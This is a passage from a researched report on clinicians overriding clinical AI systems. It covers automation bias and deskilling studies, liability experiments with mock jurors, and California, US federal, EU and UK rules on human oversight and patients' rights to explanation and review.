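Both readings start from overrides that happened, but automation bias leads clinicians not to override a system when they should. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped to build trust. For 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms, the researchers supplied a wrong rating on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer.

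When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it still fell, though by less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drops would probably differ in size in hospitals, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers.

In a 2026 experiment on cancers that AI misses, Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the set included 14 AI false negatives, far more than in normal screening. In these cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. They also looked at suspicious areas less often and more briefly with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect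 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

This supports Constance Lehman's suggestion that radiologists using CAD may have neglected areas without a mark. Even a perfect log of overrides would omit cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, because there was no alert to dismiss.

Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave six fictional cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course and could consult ChatGPT if they chose. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot and that the group with the planted errors reasoned significantly worse. The newsletter AI-Rx, describing what appears to be the same trial, reports a diagnostic score of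 84.9% with sound advice and about 14 percentage points less with the errors. Sánchez notes that the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, which is several generations older than today's language models, scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions later results that were more favourable, especially where doctors had AI training or the software was part of a collaborative routine.

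AI support may still do more good than harm. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no higher than with standard reading. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas. This shift of attention could explain both the benefits and the harms, because it helps when the software marks the right place but makes anything the software misses harder to catch.

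### Whether clinicians can still judge unaided

To override a system for good reasons, a clinician must be able to judge the case without it. Endoscopists who routinely work with AI might lose some of this ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during colonoscopy. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

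The comparison had no control group, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients where necessary, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

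They suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If they are right, reliance on the software may wear off after doctors stop using it. That would be only partly reassuring, because hospitals that embed a system do not plan to remove it.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, its 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Beginners may be different because they can also learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

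### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three answers to the question of what clinicians should do when they notice that they disagree with an AI system. It uses an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding arrives at hospital short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Medical guidelines do not settle the question.

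Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that if a system is more reliable than a practitioner, she has to align her verdict with it if she takes evidence seriously, though they worry about what this does to patient-centred medicine. Simple arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the system will be right in 69% of those disagreements (18 of every 26).

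But these are averages, and a doctor or nurse may know something about a particular patient that makes them irrelevant, as Hart did. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that a doctor who merely defers to the AI may be unable to give the patient reasons for a decision they are still responsible for.

Another answer is that humans should be able to overrule the system. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization both require this for many medical uses. Overruling is quick and keeps a person responsible. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules seldom explain when overruling is appropriate. A doctor who overruled the system in every disagreement would be right 80% of the time, the same as without it. But the rules don't require doctors to do that, and clinicians can comply with them while deferring to the system most of the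 time.

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, a second physician should give an opinion. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor cannot do with software. If both doctors are right 80% of the time and the second judges independently, the final answer will be right in about 93% of cases. That is more accurate than the system alone, but roughly a quarter of patients will need a second doctor's time.

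Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment. The delay matters less for someone like Grace, who could wait a few days for a dermatologist. The greater difficulty is keeping the second doctor independent. If the second doctor sees the system's answer and always accepts it, accuracy drops back to 90%. A radiologist already swayed by a wrong suggestion will not report a disagreement, so nobody will ask for a second opinion.

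Doctors could protect against this by recording their own view before they see the system's. Sánchez recommends something similar, but notes that nobody has yet evaluated its effect on diagnosis. Recording a view first would also take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that every disagreement must be settled in favour of either the doctor or the system. Dr Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which is neither her original plan nor the system's. Such a compromise is sensible when treatments come in degrees, but it helps less when the choice is whether to do a biopsy. They also warn against treating agreement as proof that the decision is right. In the example with independent errors, the doctor and the system are both wrong in 2% of cases, and the figure rises if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

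### What happens to the overrides afterwards

Whichever policy a doctor follows, each decision concerns one patient, and someone else has to notice that many such decisions have something in common. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used a language model to summarise the comments staff left when responding to alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* describes how they selected 3,919 comments on eight alerts from one year, after removing comments that were empty, consisted of a single character or "ok", or seemed to contain passwords.

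Patterns of overrides can reveal faults that no individual override will fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. Pharmacists and doctors shared this task, and the alert fired whenever a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished. However often doctors correctly overrode the alert, it would keep firing until someone changed the rule.

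Many hospitals may not know whether they have such a problem. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 participants in Australia gave their opinion of how well their hospitals' alerts worked. Eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, but none offered evidence. One complained that there were "too many alerts, hard to take out after we put in." A hospital could in principle edit those alerts itself. If the overrides point to a fault inside a model it has bought, the hospital may be able to change the threshold or what staff do after a flag, but it will usually need the manufacturer to change the model.

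## What protects clinicians who disagree with the system?

When Hart refused to start the fluids, no physician had yet backed him. If nobody had overheard the argument, he would have had to find a doctor himself or keep defying the charge nurse and the protocol. Even clinicians who are right to disagree can lose time, as Mitchell does in Modesto.

Some hospitals also require nurses to get permission before overriding an algorithm. In a 2023 National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed a doctor's or supervisor's permission, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, half said their employers used software to score how much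 care each patient needed, and 69% of that half said the scores did not match their own assessments.

The union was campaigning on AI when it ran these surveys, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to nurses in general, and they can't show whether the nurses or the software were right. But the 2023 answers suggest that nurses in some workplaces aren't free to override the software, although hospitals often say their staff are.

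### How jurors judge a clinician who disagreed

Clinicians may also fear a lawsuit. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected advice from an AI system and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

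In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the AI's role varied. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| The AI's part | Brain bleed | Cancer |
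|---|---|---|
| It flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50% | 64% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct flag is in a worse position than one who never had the software, while agreeing with the AI carries no such penalty. This gives clinicians an incentive to follow the system, particularly when it raises an alarm. A radiologist may, for example, order another scan to be safe.

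Hindsight makes this worse. Even on an optimistic estimate, radiologists using CAD had to dismiss thousands of false marks to find one extra cancer, but a jury would hear about the one mark that was right. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital that knows its system's positive predictive value could help defend its staff.

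In both experiments, participants read short summaries alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could weaken the effect. The experiments also cover only cases that ended in harm. Nobody has a reason to sue over an override that saves a patient, as Hart's may have done.

### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Unions have tried to get protection through contracts. In March 2026, about 2,400 mental health therapists at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California called a one-day strike, and about 23,000 nurses joined in sympathy. According to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, the therapists' union complained that Kaiser had moved the screening of patients who phoned for help from licensed clinicians to staff who needed only a high school diploma. Patients could also screen themselves with an app, which asked four questions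 about anxiety and depression when one therapist demonstrated it.

The union said its members in Southern California already had a contract limiting AI to documentation and other background tasks, and that Kaiser had refused to offer the same terms in the north because it wanted flexibility. Kaiser accused the union of a "false narrative" about technology replacing jobs. It said that AI did not replace human assessment or make care decisions, and that Kaiser had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years.

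A right to override would not fix the problem in this dispute, because there may be no clinician present to disagree when a patient's first contact is with an app or an unlicensed worker following a script.

In July, Kaiser call-centre nurses told Johnson that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety (*Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*, 2026). Because her voice is hoarse, Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls, has struggled with software that scores her empathy (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). On 1 September, nurses picketed 22 Kaiser sites to demand better staffing and a say in how Kaiser uses AI. Kaiser replied that it met or exceeded the state's staffing rules and that its nurses were among the best paid in the country (KALW, *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and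 AI*, 2026).

### What California's new law requires

The nurses' union also sponsored a state law, AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, group practices and individual physicians' offices. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires them to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of clinical decision support informs a patient's care. This applies to both nurses and doctors, within the limits of their licences.

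The law also bars these organisations from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, or using AI to direct unlicensed staff to perform one. It exempts documentation and messages that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have required much more. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March version. The Medical Board of California, the state's medical regulator, describes the next two versions in its May and August analyses, both titled *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

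| Version | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Use no AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April | Base no clinical decision solely on a system's output, and ensure that a professional exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on one |
| 2 July | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |
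| 30 September, signed | The same duty, with a revised definition of the software |

The March version would have ruled out most of the systems in this field, including ones that nurses and doctors find useful. The change between April and July matters more for anyone who wants to contest a system. The April draft required a professional to exercise judgement, while the law requires only that the professional be able to. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, overstates the duty by describing it as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgement.

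Suppose a doctor approves a batch of 50 recommendations with one click. Under the April draft, a patient or regulator could have argued that the doctor had not exercised judgement on any of them. Under the law, the hospital can answer that the doctor was free to open each case. The law does not mention batch approval and sets no minimum review time.

There are still two arguments against such a hospital. A doctor who has ten minutes for the list, or 12 seconds per patient, may be unable to exercise judgement in practice, and a hospital that sets this workload has arguably not taken reasonable steps. A system whose recommendations nobody reads is also arguably performing a clinical function independently. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether either argument works, because the law doesn't define "reasonable steps" or "independently".

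Enforcement is uncertain too. The medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and regulators keep any other powers they have. But the new section sets no fine for hospitals, and it gives nurses no procedure for filing a complaint if a manager punishes them for overriding the system.

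Newsom signed two related laws on the same day. SB 503, also in force from January, requires developers and deployers of clinical decision support to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that risk biased effects on patients, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Developers have to document their training data and tests, and hospitals have to monitor the systems they use. The documentation and monitoring could give a clinician better evidence for a challenge. SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, applies to employers generally and bars them from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone, so a manager could not rely only on a score like Pillion's.

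### The protection that California rejected

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that dealt with the consequences of disagreement. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have forbidden employers to retaliate against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's overriding or relying on a system's output. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except for any policy that required them to accept a system's output. If Henderson were in California, that exception might have covered a nurse in Hart's position, although his hospital could have replied that its sepsis protocol, not the software, required the fluids.

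When a patient sues a company over faulty software, the company may argue that the clinician's failure to catch the error was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of responsibility between the software and the harm. AB 2575 would also have removed this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, though they could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) notes, but they can still blame the clinician.

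Liz Ortega, who introduced the bill, told Capitol Weekly that healthcare workers face a "double bind" because they get blamed if they follow a system that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. The experiments with mock jurors support part of this. The jurors clearly penalized radiologists who rejected correct advice, but they treated radiologists who missed something the AI had also missed about the same as those who had no AI.

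A coalition of opponents that included the California Hospital Association said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision, which could harm patients. Their worry has some basis, since some of the overrides at the Harvard-linked practices were risky. But the final text preserved the duty to meet the standard of care and barred only retaliation for the override itself, so a hospital could still have acted against a nurse whose care was negligent.

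Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to making the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The bill tried to avoid this by stating that the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. That probably would not have been enough, because an employer accused of retaliation would nearly always blame poor care, and it is hard to see how the Commissioner could test that claim without forming some view of the care. The veto message did not discuss the superseding-cause provision, so Newsom's reasons for rejecting that part are unknown.

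### Are the definitions too broad?

Hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also argued that AB 2575 would burden tools that had worked well for years, such as basic medication alerts and established clinical scores. Technology groups added that its terms could cover note-taking and scheduling software. They said radiology software that detects tumours had already "replaced" part of radiologists' judgement, and that a ban on replacing judgement might discourage hospitals from using it. Opponents of AB 1979 made a similar case, and KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that they still considered its definition of AI too broad after the legislature passed the bill.

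This was a fair criticism of the first drafts. In early April, AB 2575 covered any computerised tool that supported decisions using algorithms based on clinical guidelines, which would include a simple drug-allergy alert. Hospitals would have had to give staff a long description of each tool at least 90 days before first using it. Legislators later removed the disclosure duties and the ban on replacing judgement, and both bills ended up covering only AI systems. The California Hospital Association had opposed AB 1979 unless legislators amended it, but ended up neutral, according to the association's *Bill Tracker*.

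California's narrower definition limits AI to systems that can infer from their input how to generate outputs. This may well exclude software that applies fixed rules, and may also exclude scores that add up points. But much of the evidence on alert fatigue and poorly designed alerts comes from such tools, and a nurse can be disciplined for ignoring them just as easily as for ignoring AI. The objection that a broader definition covers too many tools is strong when a law requires paperwork for each one, but much weaker when the law only protects clinicians who disagree. A hospital that never punishes reasonable overrides would have little to do to comply, however many tools the law covered.

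### The federal Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) would give clinicians wider protection. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so the objection about established tools fully applies to it. Employers that use such software would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals promptly override an output when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train them in how the system works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it.

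Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would meet at least quarterly and report its findings. The employer would have to review those findings, along with staff feedback about outputs that often need overriding. This part of the bill is the most likely to make individual overrides a reason to reconsider a system, but the committee would only advise, so an employer could review its report without changing anything.

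The bill's protection against retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, worse schedules, poor reviews and lost training opportunities. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Unlike AB 2575, the bill does not expressly protect someone who relied on a system that turned out to be wrong.

Employers' policies would also have to prohibit sharing data on the overrides of a specific professional, or of a group so small that its members could be identified. The rule makes exceptions for informing patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings. Managers who cannot see who overrides the system most often will find it harder to punish those clinicians. The rule would probably block the proposal by Singh and colleagues to show supervisors where each clinician's skills fall short. Hospitals could still study how a system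 performs overall, but on a ward with three night nurses even a summary might identify someone. A malpractice lawyer could still obtain the record of a dismissed alert under the exception for legal proceedings, so the rule would do little to reduce the fear of being sued.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

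Article 14 is more specific than California's "reasonable steps". A product that made its recommendations impossible to reverse would be hard to defend under Article 14. But the article regulates the system, not the employment relationship, so a doctor may have a working override button and a manager who questions every use of it. The doctor could cite the words "authority" and "support" in Article 26, though neither article specifically prohibits retaliation.

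Hospitals also won't be subject to these duties for some time. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it under the EU's medical device rules. The duties for such products were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Even then, products already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Article 14 may therefore apply last to the systems that staff have had the longest time to take for granted.

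## What can patients do about a diagnosis shaped by AI?

Laws that protect clinicians who disagree with an AI system do little for a patient whose clinician agrees with it. That patient has other options, from finding out that AI was involved to suing over the result. Most of these come from general privacy, consent and negligence law, and some apply to diagnostic software better than others.

### Finding out that AI was used

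No EU-wide rule requires hospitals to tell patients whenever software has helped a doctor reach a diagnosis, although Italy has such a duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires notice mainly for decisions that no human makes. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic devices. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed it to December 2027.

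Some American states require more. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in treatment to disclose it by the day treatment begins, except in emergencies. California's disclosure law, which took effect in 2025, covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, so it does not apply to a sepsis score that no patient sees. The messages must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them.

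A hospital may be able to meet a general disclosure duty with a sentence in its admission forms, telling patients that it uses AI but not which of their results the AI influenced. Hatherley worries that disclosure can help institutions avoid blame. That worry seems strongest for notices like this, which give the hospital some protection from blame while telling patients almost nothing they can act on.

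### Seeing and correcting the record

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and Article 16 lets them correct errors and fill in missing information. The United Kingdom kept both rights after it left the EU. Grace, the invented patient whose mole DERM classed as benign, could therefore obtain her photograph, see that the box for skin type was blank and have the hospital fill it in.

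The hospital normally has a month to respond, which is a long time for someone who may have a melanoma. Article 16 also doesn't require the hospital to rerun the software or reconsider the discharge. Grace would probably get further by phoning the clinic and saying the mole has grown.

In the United States, federal privacy rules generally give providers 30 days to supply records and 60 days to act on a request for correction. A provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. This process works well enough for correcting a wrong date of birth, but a dispute over a diagnosis will often end with the statement of disagreement, because the doctor who made the diagnosis still thinks it is right.

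### When Europeans can demand an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Patients can rely on this right only if the decision falls under Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

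Health data get extra protection. A hospital can base a fully automated decision on them only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Hospitals usually justify using health data by saying they need them to provide care, but that is not enough here. An EU hospital that let software discharge a patient like Grace with no doctor involved would almost certainly have to meet these conditions.

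Most clinical AI advises a clinician, so a hospital can reply to a patient's challenge that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) weakened this kind of reply in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

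The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include producing a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's response counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

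### Is a score that a doctor relies on a decision?

The SCHUFA ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on a score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Lawyers disagree about how far it extends. The law firm Matheson suggests in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* that it could affect companies whose automated output healthcare organisations rely on. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection authority said that AI systems that prepare decisions are comparable to credit agencies. But Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* points out that a score may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if its user relies heavily on other factors. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved.

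If courts applied the same test to hospitals, override records would become important evidence. Staff at the two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of their medication alerts, so those alerts did not determine treatment. Dermatologists overturned about two in five discharge recommendations from the later version of DERM, so they also fell far short of following it almost every time. A sepsis flag would be much more like a credit score if nearly every flagged patient received the same care.

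On this reading, Article 22 becomes more likely to apply, and to give patients rights, as clinicians take a system for granted and exercise less judgement. That seems sensible, but a patient would find it hard to prove that a doctor had relied on the system. The hospital holds the logs, and a doctor who follows a score out of habit may sincerely believe they are using their own judgement, as the Dutch GP apparently did. Frequent agreement with the system doesn't prove reliance either, since a good doctor and an accurate system should usually reach the same answer independently.

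In SCHUFA, the CJEU feared that companies, such as a credit agency and a bank, could escape Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. That concern applies less to a hospital that runs the software on its own records. The judgment does not settle when a diagnostic score counts as a decision, but the most defensible view is that it does when clinicians act on it almost automatically, and does not when they weigh it against an examination and other tests.

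The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

### What the explanation has to contain

Another credit case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This did not explain the refusal, and the information the company sent her suggested that her credit was good.

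The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The company had to explain its procedure and principles concisely and in plain language, however complicated the calculation was. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

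The CJEU suggested that an explanation could be sufficient if it told a person how far different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such counterfactual explanations seldom prove that a particular decision was wrong, so a patient could receive one and still lack grounds for a reversal. The separate right to see one's data may be more useful, because a patient can use it to find a wrong entry or a missing fact.

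The ruling is stronger on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was incompatible with this requirement. If the decision about the patient fell under Article 22, a manufacturer that refused to release DERM's scores as trade secrets could not settle the matter itself.

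Both cases took years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, and its decision became final. The company supplied no further information, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the decision. The CJEU did not rule until February 2025. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy cannot wait that long.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the person affected considers that the decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

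This does not cover diagnosis generally, though it would suit patients very well if it did. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, which falls under a different part of the Act from Annex III. Annex III lists only a few healthcare uses, including emergency patient triage, ambulance dispatch and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services.

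| Use of AI in an EU hospital | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software discharges a patient with a mole and no doctor looks | Almost certainly applies | Probably does not apply |
| A ward's sepsis flag starts treatment and staff nearly always comply | Arguable after SCHUFA | Probably does not apply |
| A triage score helps an emergency nurse decide who is seen first | Depends on how closely the nurse follows it | Covers this use |
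| A radiologist considers software's marks on a mammogram | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, though the start date is less clear than it should be. The original *EU AI Act* set a general start date of 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the Chapter III rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not appear to cover it.

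However, Chapter III also contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A hospital could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. A patient could reply that Annex III already lists emergency triage, and that legislators would have said so if they had meant to postpone Article 86. Until a court or regulator settles this, patients cannot count on having the right before December 2027.

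### Asking a person to look again

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new rules allow more automated decisions in general but keep most of the old restrictions for health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the patient about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

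Grace's discharge would qualify, so she could insist that a person look at her case. A hospital could not safely avoid this by having someone approve a day's discharges with one click, because that would hardly be meaningful involvement. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it. Their own test depends on what the human contributed, which may prove easier to judge on a ward than how strongly a doctor drew on a score.

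Martha's Rule gives patients in English hospitals a faster route to a review of their care. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family's concerns about her condition went unheeded. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Under the rule, patients, relatives and staff can call at any hour for an urgent review by a different team, usually one with critical care experience. At least once a day, staff must also ask patients or their families how the patient is doing.

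NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025 and said that 241 of them, about one in 20, led to potentially life-saving interventions. These patients might have received the same care later without a call, so the figure is not a count of lives saved. But even if only some would otherwise have died, the benefit is large for the number of reviews.

Martha's Rule is useful to patients whose care AI has shaped partly because it has nothing to do with AI. A mother whose son looks worse despite a low risk score only has to say that he is getting worse. She does not need to know that software produced the score, obtain an explanation or prove an error. This avoids most of the information problem, but the rule covers only acute deterioration in hospital, so Grace could not use it for her mole. The reviewing team may see the same reassuring score, so it matters that they examine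 the patient.

### When there is no clinician to ask

Human review is possible only where someone is available to do it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* considers systems in sub-Saharan Africa whose output leads to action without a clinician having to review it. One is CAD4TB, which checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and can run in remote places with no internet connection and no trained reader. In two groups of patients in Tanzania, it scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

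The paper argues that patients screened this way are not told that software read their X-ray, receive no explanation and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the reading. If the software misses the disease, the patient may go home untreated and infect others. In Ghana, some patients reach a triage chatbot directly through a mobile phone service, and they may rely mainly on its advice when deciding whether to seek care.

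The paper proposes that no autonomous system should produce a final result that nobody can review. Before buying a system, a health ministry would ask whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has looked at it. The test is practical because a ministry can write it into a contract without waiting for new legislation.

This requirement is harder to meet where software is used because there were never any radiologists. A strict rule could leave some patients with no reading at all, which would probably be worse than an imperfect one. For tuberculosis, a better safeguard might be to let anyone with a persistent cough have a sputum test even if the software found nothing, because that checks the result without a radiologist. The paper includes no patient interviews or tests of its proposals, so it cannot show how often people object to these results or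 what happens when they do.

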